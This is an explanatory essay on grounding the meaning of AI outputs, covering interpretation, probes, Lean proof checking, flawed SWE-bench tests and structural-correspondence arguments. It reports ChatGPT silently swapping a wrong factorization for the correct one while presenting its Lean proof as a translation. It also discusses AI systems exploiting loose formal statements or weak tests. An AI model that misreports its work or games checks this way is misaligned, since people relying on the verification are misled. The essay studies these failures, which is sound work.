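# Grounding the meaning of AI outputs in checkable structure: between relativism and a single correct interpretation

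## What would it mean for an AI's output to be grounded and still open to interpretation?

A large language model is a computer program that outputs only strings of characters. People take those strings to be about towns, drugs, court cases or lines of code, and act on them, but a string is neither true nor false until something connects it to a subject. Grounding is whatever connects a symbol, or a state inside the machine, to what it is about, beyond the meaning an onlooker gives it. Philosophers and computer scientists have argued for decades over whether a machine's symbols or states can be grounded. The meaning of an output also seems to depend partly on what somebody wants it for, and if so, it is unclear how facts about the world could ever show that the output is wrong.

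### The distance to a town

In a hypothetical example, someone asks an AI assistant how far it is to the next town, and it answers "12 km away". The town is 12 km away by road and 9 km away in a straight line. A cyclist who wants to know when she will arrive takes the answer to mean the distance by road, so for her it is true. A radio engineer planning a link between two masts takes it to mean the straight-line distance, so for him it is false, and if he doesn't notice, he will order equipment for a path a third longer than the real one. If the assistant had answered "15 km away", it would have been wrong under both interpretations. Each person's goal determines how they interpret the answer, but whether it is true under that interpretation depends on the actual distance.

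To state this generally, let *o* be an output, *I* an interpretation and *w* the world as it is. An interpretation gives the output content by fixing the circumstances in which the output would be true. The goal *g* selects *I* from a set *A* of admissible interpretations, which in the example are road distance and straight-line distance. Once *I* is selected, *I* and *w* determine whether *o* is true, regardless of what anyone wants.

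In *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025) developed a formal framework similar to this schema. They treat "Paris" as a string of five letters until a user maps it to a proposition, such as that Paris is the capital of France. A proposition is a set of possible worlds, true if the actual world belongs to the set, and one string can map to several propositions. They define an answer as sound if every proposition it maps to is among those that an ideally well-informed person could have drawn from reliable content. In the town example, if "12 km away" maps to both the road claim and the straight-line claim, the answer fails even for the cyclist, because reliable content does not support the straight-line claim. "12 km by road" passes. They also derive a stricter rule for cases where people in different situations might type the same question word for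 word. The safe answer then contains only what holds for all of them. "12 km by road, 9 km in a straight line" would serve both the cyclist and the engineer. Because soundness is judged against what people know rather than the world itself, a sound answer can still be false where the reliable sources are mistaken.

A monist, in the sense used here, holds that *A* always has exactly one member, whatever anyone's purpose. (This is unrelated to the doctrine that reality is one substance.) A relativist holds that an interpretation is correct only relative to a standpoint, and that nothing outside the standpoint can refute it. Some relativists would say that nothing beyond the standpoint limits *A*, so a determined reader can make any string mean anything. Others would say that truth itself varies, so the same output under the same interpretation in the same world can be true from one standpoint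 and false from another. A bounded pluralist (a label used here, not the name of an established school) holds that *A* can have several members and still exclude most candidates.

The example of the cyclist and the engineer does not support relativism. It resembles temperature measurement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Relativism* notes that a temperature measurement is relative to a scale, but that philosophers do not normally count this as relativism. Relativists typically also claim that there is no vantage point outside the frameworks from which anyone could settle the matter. In this example there is one, because either person can check the other's figure on a map. The example does not settle whether the relativists' stronger claim holds elsewhere, which depends on the philosophical arguments about relativism.

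A monist can also dismiss the example by arguing that "12 km away" is an abbreviation, and that spelling out what the questioner asked leaves only one interpretation, which the engineer got wrong. That reply is fair as long as there is a questioner to consult.

The answer "15 km away" is the awkward case, because someone set on defending it could point to a scenic route through the hills that happens to be 15 km long. If that route is admissible, no measurement can refute any answer, because another interpretation is always available. The defense feels like cheating because nobody's goal called for the scenic route, and its defender looked for it only after the answer had failed. A bounded pluralist needs limits on *A* that hold before anyone checks the answer, and must explain where those limits come from.

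### Outputs and internal states

People interpret the assistant's text. Researchers also interpret the numbers inside the assistant while it computes the text, and those take some explaining.

*The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes how a language model works. The model splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words such as "-ing", or punctuation marks. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through many layers of arithmetic to calculate a probability for every token that might come next. During training, an automatic procedure compares this prediction with the token that did come next and adjusts the model's parameters to make that token more probable and the others less so. OpenAI's GPT-3, an early large model, has more than a hundred billion parameters, and developers train models of this kind on hundreds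 of billions of words. Nobody enters a definition of "town" or "kilometre", but tokens that occur in similar contexts end up with vectors that lie close together.

A network's activations are the internal vectors it computes as it processes an input. They have no labels, so to find out what information they carry, a researcher can train a probe, a small separate model that predicts some property from the activations. Coelho Mollo and Millière describe work by Liétard and colleagues, who probed several language models for the GPS coordinates of cities and for whether two countries share a border. All the models did better than chance, and the larger ones did better than the smaller. A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the network uses it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) goes further, arguing that a mapping from internal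 states to something outside the model does not establish that the model represents that thing, since models of different design can have similar internal geometries while responding to different properties of the input.

An intervention tests whether the network uses the information a probe finds. The researcher changes the activations and observes the output. Suppose, continuing the invented example, that a probe reads "12 km" off the assistant's activations. The researcher alters them until the probe reads 20, then lets the computation continue. If the answer becomes "20 km away", and the estimated cycling time grows to match, the network was using that activity as a distance of some sort. If nothing changes, the probe had found activity that correlated with the distance but that the network wasn't using for these outputs.

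Even a clean result doesn't settle whether the activation represents road distance or straight-line distance. For most towns the two increase together, and an intervention that changes one changes the other. The researcher would have to find places where the road is long but the straight line is short, such as two villages on opposite banks of an estuary. The monist also can't reply here that the questioner could say which distance was meant, because an activation has no questioner.

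### The symbol grounding problem

The worry that a machine's symbols mean something only to the people who read them is much older than language models. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the standard statement of it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked how the interpretation of a formal symbol system could belong to the system itself, instead of being "parasitic on the meanings in our heads". He had in mind the AI programs of the time, which manipulated symbols by explicit rules based only on the symbols' shapes.

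The philosopher John Searle had already imagined a man who knows no Chinese but follows rules so well that his written replies pass for a Chinese speaker's. The man doesn't understand the Chinese, and Searle concluded that a computer following the same rules wouldn't either. Harnad's own illustration is a Chinese-to-Chinese dictionary. Learning Chinese from it as a second language would be very hard, though codebreakers manage something like it with ancient scripts because they already have a first language and experience of the world. He thought learning Chinese from it as a first language would be impossible, because every definition would lead only to more symbols in need of definition.

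His remedy was to ground words in sensory input. To tell a horse from a mule, a system needs internal copies of the shapes that horses cast on the eye, and a learned filter that keeps only the features that reliably separate horses from everything else. The word "horse" names whatever gets through the filter, and the system can build further words out of grounded ones.

Harnad noted that almost anything can be interpreted as following a rule, even a thermostat, which contains no written rule about turning on the furnace below 70 degrees. For a real symbol system, he required the interpretation to work across the whole system, not just for one convenient part. This requirement excludes many candidates from *A*, but it doesn't supply grounding. A dictionary has a thoroughly systematic interpretation but, on Harnad's view, still means nothing without a reader. An account of AI outputs could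 therefore limit their interpretations without grounding their meaning, or the reverse.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models still face a grounding problem, even though they compute with numbers instead of applying hand-written rules to symbols. They call it the vector grounding problem. In a model trained only on text, the numbers represent statistical relations among tokens, and nothing obviously connects them to coconuts or trees. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five things people mean by grounding: a word may connect to a thing in the world, to sensory representations, to other words, to a conversation partner's understanding, or to a store of facts. Only the first, which they call referential grounding, would solve the problem, because the other four connect representations to more representations. The published version of *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026)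 argues that a model trained on text alone can have referential grounding if its states carry information about the world and have a history of selection that gave them the function of carrying it.

Harnad disagreed, replying in *Vector Grounding?* (2023) that vectors are symbols too, and that a model's words are grounded for its users but not for the model. He accepted that most words can get their meaning from other words, but argued that a minimal set of around a thousand must be grounded directly in the ability to recognise and handle the things they name. In *Language Writ Large* (2024), he said he was surprised by how much ChatGPT could do without that ability. Floridi and colleagues argue that language models get around the grounding problem without solving it, by drawing on content that people have already grounded. Rhee's *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) objects to the idea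 that words are hooked to objects, because nobody can inspect such a hook in another person either. People credit a speaker with referring to Paris because she answers questions about it, draws the right distinctions and accepts corrections. On this view, a language model could have at most a derivative kind of reference, inherited from human language. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided on whether models understand what they read and write.

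In *Syntax, semantics, and symbol grounding, simplified*, Armstrong (2020) replaces the question of whether an agent's symbols are grounded with the question of what they are grounded *as*, and in what contexts. The new question is more useful here than whether an AI understands, and it allows more than one right answer, as well as many wrong ones. Armstrong imagines an encyclopaedia in Linear A, an undeciphered Minoan script. A short bilingual text would be enough to decipher all of it. No short text could do the same for a random string carrying as much information, because the key would have to contain all the facts itself. An interpretation whose key must supply all the content gets none of it from the symbols, so the size of the key gives a rough way to tell right interpretations from wrong ones.

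### Whose goal?

So far "goal" has meant what the cyclist or the engineer wants, but it can also mean what training rewarded or what a person explaining the system wants to know. Training first rewards predicting the next token. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out, in a blog post also called *The Vector Grounding Problem*, that developers then train modern chatbots further for helpfulness, harmlessness and factual accuracy. This training shapes which internal states the network has before anyone uses it. Among people explaining the system, an auditor might want to predict where the assistant will fail and a developer might want to repair it, so each will look for a different description of the same activations. Confusing these kinds of goals leads to bad arguments, such as concluding that training left the content of a state undecided because an auditor's purpose influences how she describes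 it.

The explainer's goal matters most in mechanistic interpretability, the study of the computations inside a network. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) challenges the assumption that a network has one natural division into parts, and argues that the right level of description depends largely on researchers' goals. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) formalizes this point. It counts a simpler causal model as an interpretation of a circuit (the part of a network that performs some task) if the model's output stays within a fixed error of the circuit's output. Different models qualify at different levels of abstraction. Even the circuit qualifies as an interpretation of itself, although that interpretation is useless despite being accurate.

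An output can have several acceptable interpretations without every interpretation being acceptable. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (2026) makes the quality of an explanation depend on the interpreter's goals and abilities, but treats faithfulness, whether the explanation's steps match the model's own mechanisms, as a separate test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) comes closest to bounded pluralism. It denies that a network has a single correct explanation, but holds that finding the explanation becomes an objective problem of inference once researchers have specified their explanatory project. It also concedes that its framework doesn't prevent researchers from choosing a project that favours the explanation they prefer.

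This matters in practice because people hope to rely on such explanations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a gap between what models can do and what anyone knows about how they do it, and suggests that mechanistic work could help people evaluate, predict and control models' behaviour. Suppose an auditor reports that a certain pattern of activity in the invented assistant encodes road distance, and an ambulance service relies on that report to dispatch vehicles. If the pattern actually encodes straight-line distance, the error will be small in open country but noticeable at the estuary. Armstrong gives a similar example. An agent feels fear and disgust together only when it is cold, so an observer labels the combination "cold" and uses it to predict the temperature correctly, although the agent has no such concept. The label fails if something frightens and disgusts the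 agent on a warm day. Coelho Mollo and Millière add that whatever content a model's states have may not match human concepts at all, in which case the auditor's candidate labels might not include the right one.

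## What does a proof checker or a test suite verify about an AI's output?

An auditor's label for a pattern of activity inside a network is hard to test, but a computer can check some outputs mechanically. A proof checker can go through a mathematical proof step by step, and a test suite can run a piece of code and compare its behavior with what was expected. Anyone who repeats the check gets the same result, whatever they want from the AI. These are the strictest checks on an AI's output, so they are a good test of how much a check can settle about what the output means.

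### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking proofs in a formal language. OpenAI and Harmonic, a smaller AI company, both use one called Lean. The user first writes the theorem as a formal statement, using definitions from Lean's library. Lean treats the statement as a type, and a proof of it is any expression, called a term, that has that type. A proof of "if A, then B" is a function that turns any proof of A into a proof of B. A proof that some number has a certain property is a pair consisting of the number and a proof that it has the property. Writing these terms by hand would be tedious for a long argument, so people and AI models write short commands called tactics, and Lean assembles the term from them.

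Lean then passes the finished term to its kernel, a fairly small program that checks every step against the rules of the logic and accepts or rejects the whole. The result of this check doesn't depend on how anyone found the proof, which is useful when the author is an AI model and few people can follow the mathematics. OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* in August 2026. The company noze said it had no standing to judge the results, but it discussed how OpenAI guaranteed them. *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) notes that each result came with a formal proof that a machine can re-check.

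A proof can compile in Lean and still be worthless, because the keyword "sorry" leaves a gap in a proof and users can add axioms of their own. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) therefore counts a translation into Lean as successful only if it compiles without "sorry" or added axioms. If a proof meets that condition and Lean's kernel has no bugs, acceptance means that the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms and the definitions it uses. The kernel cannot check whether the formal statement expresses what the mathematician meant.

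An old and difficult question about boxes shows how the two can come apart. Is there a rectangular box whose edges, face diagonals and long diagonal through the middle all have whole-number lengths? Let the edges be *a*, *b* and *c*, the face diagonals *d*, *e* and *f*, and the long diagonal *g*. By Pythagoras's theorem, the question asks for natural numbers that satisfy four equations:

*a*² + *b*² = *d*²
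*a*² + *c*² = *e*²
*b*² + *c*² = *f*²
*a*² + *b*² + *c*² = *g*²

Suppose someone types exactly this into Lean. In Lean the natural numbers start at 0, so *a* = 0, *b* = 3, *c* = 4 is a solution, with face diagonals 3, 4 and 5 and a long diagonal of 5. The proof term consists of these seven numbers and four pieces of arithmetic, such as 9 + 16 = 25. The kernel correctly accepts it, because the numbers satisfy the equations. But the "box" is a flat 3-by-4 rectangle. The person forgot to require that *a*, *b* and *c* be greater than zero, which made a hard problem trivial. An AI model searching for any proof the kernel will accept would find the flat box long before it found a real one.

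### An Erdős problem with two versions

A similar case arose in late November 2025, when people began sharing the news that Aristotle, Harmonic's AI system, had proved Erdős problem 124 in Lean without help. The problem is one of many open questions left by the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős. In a discussion among Lean users, archived as *Erdos 124 AI Solution* (Zulip Chat Archive, 2025), Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London and a leading advocate of Lean, replied that someone who knew Erdős's problems should confirm that the formal statement was correct before anyone got too excited.

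Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that collects the problems, did so a few hours later. He confirmed that the proof was correct and that Erdős had asked the question it answered. But Erdős had asked two versions. The harder one is in a 1996 paper he wrote with Burr, Graham and Li, and Aristotle's solution appeared to have no bearing on it. The easier one, in two fairly obscure problem collections from 1997, lacks a hypothesis, and without it the answer follows from a known result, Brown's criterion. Bloom put the difficulty at the level of a mathematics competition and doubted that anyone had thought seriously about the problem before.

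The kernel made no mistake, and the formal statement was faithful to words that Erdős had published, but it's unclear whether he meant them. Bloom suggested that Erdős might have had the hard version in mind and written it down wrongly, but called this pure speculation. He also noted that the 1996 paper doesn't mention the easy argument either, which is weak evidence that its four authors had overlooked it. Erdős died in 1996, so we can't follow the monist's advice and ask him. Someone who keeps a list of Erdős's published questions can reasonably mark this one as solved, but someone working on the 1996 problem can't, because Aristotle's proof doesn't prove the harder version, whatever anyone's purposes are.

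Boris Alexeev used Aristotle to complete the Lean proof for another Erdős problem, number 367, but wrote the final formal statement by hand to guard against AI exploits, according to an account quoted in Feedbagel's *AI-Assisted Mathematical Problem Solving*.

### Proofs that do not match their papers

A formal proof can establish the intended theorem without matching the argument that people read. In September 2026 OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations for fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. The model's answer was that solutions can break down in finite time. According to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI's AI solving problems*, the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution, and formalization and verification took another 17. OpenAI published a paper and Lean code that it described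 as a formalization of the paper's results.

Bastounis and colleagues compared the paper with the Lean code and found that they differ. In one lemma, the paper bounds a function and its derivatives (its rates of change) in terms of another function, the input. The bound uses four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The closest Lean theorem is weaker because it requires five more. It needs the extra derivative because the Lean code adds up a series whose terms shrink as the fourth power of the frequency, while the terms in the paper's series shrink roughly as the cube. The Lean bound on an effect of pressure also contains a quantity that the paper's bound does not, and its proof is different.

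They also produced the effect on purpose with a small example. The polynomial *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave ChatGPT a bad proof of this, which factored the polynomial as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)², and asked it to write that argument in Lean. The factorization is wrong, because when *x* is 0 the polynomial equals 1 and the product equals −1. ChatGPT returned a Lean proof that compiled, but it had used the correct factorization, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1), without mentioning the change. A reader who knew only that Lean had accepted the translation would wrongly conclude that the original proof was valid.

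None of this makes the Navier–Stokes theorem false. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim that the written proof is wrong, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* reports that Hansen thinks the Lean code does contain a solution to the problem. OpenAI responded that its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician can rely on the Lean code to settle whether solutions can break down, but not to support using the four-derivative bound in her own work, because Lean checked a five-derivative bound.

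Bastounis and colleagues don't estimate how often models mistranslate, and a handful of chosen examples can't give an error rate. They do prove that resolving the ambiguities of ordinary mathematical writing, as a faithful translation requires, is harder than the halting problem. The halting problem asks whether an arbitrary computer program will ever stop, and no algorithm can solve it for every program. This kind of result rules out a translator that is guaranteed to work on every text. A translator could still be right about nearly everything mathematicians actually write, just as programmers can usually tell whether their own programs will stop.

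OpenAI's next release, on October 6, 2026, was far larger, with 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. They came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems to the unreleased model, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reports that the average result took about as much computing power as three hours of ChatGPT Pro thinking, and that OpenAI promised to add more Lean proofs as they became available. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), citing OpenAI's repository, reports that about 42% of the main results had a Lean formalization by late November.

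Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) describes a sign error that invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others relied on. Mint reports that OpenAI revised 14 more to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations. Errors in statements and hypotheses are the worrying ones for anyone who relies on Lean, because a badly stated theorem can still have a flawless proof. According to Infobae, the MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland expects most of the results to be right or fixable, but thinks some of the proofs will contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is concerned about the more than half that Lean has not checked.

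The manuscripts are also hard to read. Infobae mentions a mathematician who couldn't understand the paper on one of his favourite problems. With a Lean proof, he could confirm that the formal theorem holds, but he would still have to work out what the paper adds to his subject. He can at least examine the paper. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI announced later in October that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory used in physics, but kept the 1,147-page proof private while a committee of five physicists decided what to do with it. Until OpenAI releases the proof, it gives outsiders no checkable structure.

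### What passing a test suite means

Programmers rarely write formal proofs that their programs work. They mostly rely on tests, which run a program on particular inputs and compare the results with the expected ones. Passing a test suite establishes less than passing a proof checker, because a proof covers every case in its statement, whereas tests cover only the inputs somebody thought to try. Tests, like the statement of a proof, may also fail to express what people wanted.

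SWE-bench Verified, a widely used measure of AI programming ability, can be used to study this. It contains 500 tasks from 12 public Python projects. In each task, the model receives a description of a problem and the project's code from before developers fixed the problem. It then writes a change without seeing the tests that will check it. Some of these tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is fixed. Others already pass on the old code and should still pass, to check whether the change broke anything else.

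In OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), the company reported an audit of 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task. They found serious flaws in the tests or the description of 59.4% of them:

- In 35.5%, the tests demanded details of implementation that the description didn't mention. One task asked for a diagram tool to read Python's type hints, but the tests imported a function named "get_annotation", so a correct solution that called the function anything else failed.
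- In 18.8%, the tests checked for extra functions. One description covered a single fault in a routine for finding roots in modular arithmetic, but the tests came from a change that had repaired three faults.
- The remaining 5.1% had other problems.

The 138 tasks were ones that a model often failed, so the 59.4% doesn't apply to the benchmark as a whole. But it does mean that at least 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%, are faulty. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* labels the benchmark "Flawed" but repeats the organization's earlier estimate of a 5–10% error rate, which looks too low unless Epoch was counting only more serious faults.

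Some models passed the flawed tests anyway. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter called "edit_only" that the description didn't clearly ask for. The model's reasoning included information from the release notes for Django, the project in question, and its solution used the name. The developers' change was probably in its training data. A solution that passes for this reason meets the developers' intention because the model was trained on their answer, so it is poor evidence that the model could infer the intention of someone whose code was not in its training data.

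OpenAI recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, and then audited that too. In July 2026 it reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken, and it withdrew its recommendation. A review by AI agents under human supervision found 200 broken tasks, and a separate review by engineers found 249. *SWE-bench Pro is even worse*, a forum post about an independent audit, put the share of unsolvable tasks at 15–24%. OpenAI found that some tests were too strict and others were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers named weak tests as the main fault in 9.4% of all tasks, and the agents in 4.1%. The best models had passed 80.3% of the tasks. If 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, whether by guessing the hidden requirements, remembering them or getting past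 weak tests.

METR, an organization that measures what AI systems can do, studied how often projects would want a change that passes their tests. For *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three of the projects reviewed 296 changes written by AI models, without being told who or what had written them. The maintainers also rejected about a third of the human-written changes that the projects had accepted years earlier, so METR adjusted for their strictness. Even after that adjustment, they would have accepted about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. The models got one attempt, with no chance to respond to comments, and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current models may do better.

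The maintainers gave different kinds of reasons. Some changes worked but didn't follow the project's style. A user who only wants the bug fixed could be happy with such a change, but someone who has to maintain the code for ten years could reasonably refuse it. Other changes failed to fix the problem or broke something elsewhere, even though they had passed every test, so they were failures for the user as well as the maintainer.

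METR and OpenAI seem to disagree about how often the tests wrongly reject good work, but they measured different things. OpenAI's engineers judged whether the tests would reject some correct solution. METR's maintainers also reviewed some changes that had failed the tests, and found one they would accept for only 1 of 27 issues. Both results can be right, because a test that would reject some correct solution may have been run only on changes that maintainers would have rejected anyway. METR's sample was also very small.

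### Can people check the specification too?

A formal statement or a test suite is a specification, and a natural response to all these cases is to check it before relying on it. People can prove consequences that should follow from the statement, try it on known examples, or have two people formalize the problem separately and see whether Lean can prove the versions equivalent.

The box problem shows what each method catches. Anyone who tries to prove that every solution has positive volume will fail and soon discover the flat box. Trying known cases might not help. A box with edges 44, 117 and 240 is a well-known near miss, because its face diagonals are whole numbers but its long diagonal is not. The faulty statement correctly rejects this box, so a tester who tried only that case would be reassured. Comparing the work of two independent formalizers would expose the mistake if only one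 of them forgot to exclude zero, because the flat box would satisfy only that person's version. If both forgot, their versions would agree. Two people who formalized problem 124 from Erdős's 1997 collections would probably both have written the easy version, because their source omitted a hypothesis.

Epoch AI built a benchmark of 68 Erdős conjectures. It took 50 of the formal statements from a public library that Google DeepMind maintains and had AI write the other 18. In *Announcing FrontierMath Erdos*, Epoch warned that its staff were not Lean experts and that errors might remain. It reports that Bloom reviewed each AI-written statement for faithfulness to the original problem. Each submitted proof must then pass Comparator, a program that checks it against the trusted statement. So a person judges each of those 18 statements once, and software can check any number of proofs against it.

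A four-line statement about boxes is much easier to read than a thousand-page proof. But a short statement can depend on long definitions, and a mistake in one of them changes what the statement means even though its wording stays the same. In the discussion of problem 124, Buzzard pointed out that Lean's main library didn't yet have the definitions needed to state the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem in mathematics. The conjecture equates two quantities, and the library defined neither. Someone would have to write those definitions and have someone else check them.

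The programming benchmarks show that such reviews can miss serious flaws. To make SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI had three experts examine each of 1,699 tasks from an earlier collection, and kept 500 that seemed sound. A later, more thorough review still found serious flaws in at least 82 of them. SWE-bench Pro was meant to improve on SWE-bench Verified but did no better. OpenAI now hopes that experienced developers will write tasks specifically for testing models, to replace those taken from old discussions between colleagues who already understood each other.

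Checking the specification still requires interpretation, because somebody has to decide which consequences to expect. But the interpretation is narrower and more public, and people can argue about one condition at a time. Someone who wants a box to put things in will require every edge to be longer than zero, and will reject the flat solution. A geometer who counts a rectangle as a limiting case of a box might leave that condition out and accept the flat solution as a correct answer to an easy question. Both would reject a cube with edges of length 1, because the diagonal of each face is the square root of 2.

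## Can matching structure alone fix what an AI's internal states mean?

A proof checker needs a formal statement to check a proof against. Activity inside a network comes with no such statement, so researchers have compared the arrangement of a network's states with the arrangement of things in the world. The two can match in the way a subway map matches a subway. The map's dots and lines look nothing like stations and tunnels, but neighbouring dots stand for neighbouring stations. This is a structural correspondence, a mapping under which relations among the dots mirror relations among the stations. If a network's states correspond to towns or colours in this way, perhaps that alone determines what the states are about. The monist would then have a way to settle what activations mean, even though there is no questioner to consult.

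### Colours, places and dates

Two studies make this look promising. Developers have long since replaced the models in both, but researchers keep returning to the results.

In *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021) tested the 18 most common colour terms from a survey in which 51 people named 330 colour samples. They located each term in CIELAB, a three-dimensional colour space in which the distance between two colours reflects how different they look to people. Then they ran the terms through BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, three language models trained only on text, and recorded the resulting vectors.

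For each of the 153 pairs of terms, the researchers compared how similar the colours look with how similar the vectors are. The agreement was real but modest. With the terms in matched sentences, BERT's best layer reached a rank correlation of 0.24. This means that, for two pairs of terms picked at random, the vectors and the colour space match on which pair is more alike about 62% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. When the researchers shuffled the colours among the terms, the correlation was no longer significant. They also fitted a linear map from vectors to colour coordinates. For BERT, it explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did with the coordinates shuffled. An older method, fastText, gives each word a single fixed vector based on the words found near it. It did almost as well as BERT on the same tests, scoring 0.23 and 72 points.

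Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Meta's pretrained Llama-2 models. They ran the names of 39,585 places through the models and saved the activations at the last token of each name. Then they trained a linear probe to predict latitude and longitude from those activations, and tested it on places left out of its training. For the largest model, the predictions explained 91% of the variation in the true coordinates (an *R*² of 0.91). Similar probes reached an *R*² of 0.84 for the year in which historical figures died and 0.89 for the release dates of songs, films and books. For places within New York City, which are mostly obscure, *R*² was only 0.36.

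Gurnee and Tegmark recognized that this could mislead if the model stores only which country each place is in. The probe could learn where each country is from the coordinates in its training examples and put every place near the middle of the right one, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they withheld one country at a time while training the probe. The error for each place was the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true location than its own predicted position was, so random guessing would score 0.5. Withholding countries raised the error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to put an unseen country in the right direction but not in the right position, which Gurnee and Tegmark called weak evidence that the model had learned some geography of its own.

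Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, re-examined the same places and found the worry mostly justified. Predicting each place's coordinates from its country's average gives an *R*² of about 0.96, compared with 0.88 for the probe on the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Within countries, the correlation between the probe's predicted latitude and the true latitude was only 0.35. When Barenholtz withheld whole continents, the probe's predictions were worse than a constant guess at the average position of the withheld places. On nearly 6,000 places, the typical error was about 760 km.

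The geometry is also more complex than a straight timeline. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) used Gurnee and Tegmark's data to fit flexible curves and surfaces to Llama-2's activations for release dates and for places in the United States. A curve can still preserve the order of the years, so the activations still correspond to the dates, but the curve's exact shape depends partly on which kinds of shape the researcher chooses to fit.

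### Newman's objection

The philosophical problem with structural correspondence long predates these experiments. In *The Analysis of Matter* (1927), Bertrand Russell argued that people can infer only the structure of the physical world beyond their perceptions. The mathematician Max Newman replied in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928) that knowing only the structure of that world would mean knowing almost nothing about it.

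Any three objects, such as a teapot, a bicycle and the Moon, can be given the same structure as three ordered states of a network, such as low, middle and high activity of one neuron. There are six ways to pair the states with the objects. One pairs low with the teapot, middle with the Moon and high with the bicycle. We can then define a relation *R* that one object bears to another if its state comes earlier in the order. The teapot bears *R* to the Moon and the bicycle, and the Moon bears *R* to the bicycle, so the objects have exactly the same order structure as the states. The other five pairings work just as well, each with its own version of *R*.

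*R* is a legitimate relation even though it only copies the order of the states onto the objects. In logic, a relation is a set of ordered pairs, and that set exists as soon as the objects do. Any three things therefore have a relation with the same structure as the states. This could fail only if there were fewer than three. The same is true of larger structures. Eighteen colour terms can be paired with any 18 objects in about 6.4 quadrillion ways, and every pairing carries the full pattern of similarities over to the objects. If the claim were only that *some* relation matches, the vectors for "violet" and "turquoise" would correspond to kitchen utensils as well as they do to colours.

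Abdou and colleagues claimed more than that. They chose in advance both the relation, which was how similar colours look to people, and the pairing, which matched the vector for "violet" with the samples that people called violet. With both fixed, the match could fail, and it did when they shuffled the colours. But the pairing came from English speakers. The experiment therefore shows that vectors for colour words carry some of the structure of colour, given that the words are already about colours, without showing that the structure made them about colours.

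Once somebody has fixed the relation, the structure alone can sometimes determine the pairing. If the three objects are villages and the relation is "further north than", only one of the six pairings preserves the order. But the villages may be in the same order by altitude, and then the states match both relations.

Symmetry causes a different problem. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues, 2026) sets out to explain why language models' vectors for the twelve months lie roughly on a circle in calendar order. If the circle were perfectly even, rotating the months by any number of places or reversing their order would leave the distances between them unchanged. With twelve rotations for each calendar direction, 24 pairings of points with months would fit equally well, so the distances alone couldn't distinguish January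 from July. A researcher could narrow the pairings down by noting which point lies near "ski", but only if she already knew what "ski" meant. A whole vocabulary is much less symmetrical than a circle, so it may leave few possible pairings or only one. Even then, someone has to specify which relation in the world the distances should match.

### Putnam's permutation argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that the problem remains even if we know which sentences are true. The best-known version of his argument, in *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), uses an example about cats and cherries, but the example here uses villages.

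Suppose three villages, Alder, Birch and Cedar, lie in that order from north to south. Under the ordinary interpretation, each name refers to its own village, and "is north of" applies to the pairs Alder–Birch, Alder–Cedar and Birch–Cedar. We can instead shift each name by one place, so that "Alder" refers to Birch, "Birch" to Cedar and "Cedar" to Alder. If we shift the villages in each pair the same way, "is north of" applies to Birch–Cedar, Birch–Alder and Cedar–Alder.

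The new list cancels out the change in what the names refer to. "Alder is north of Birch" is now about Birch and Cedar, and it is still true because that pair is on the new list. "Cedar is north of Alder" is now about Alder and Birch, in that order, and it is still false because that pair isn't on the new list.

The words of a language can be reassigned to different objects without changing the truth value of any sentence. Let π be any permutation of the objects, that is, any rule that sends each object to exactly one object, with no two sent to the same object and none left out. Suppose each name that referred to *x* now refers to π(*x*), and each predicate that applied to *x* now applies to π(*x*). A simple sentence is then true exactly when it was true before. Words such as "not" and "and" only combine the truth values of simpler sentences, and "every" and "some" range over the same objects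 as before, so more complicated sentences keep their truth values too.

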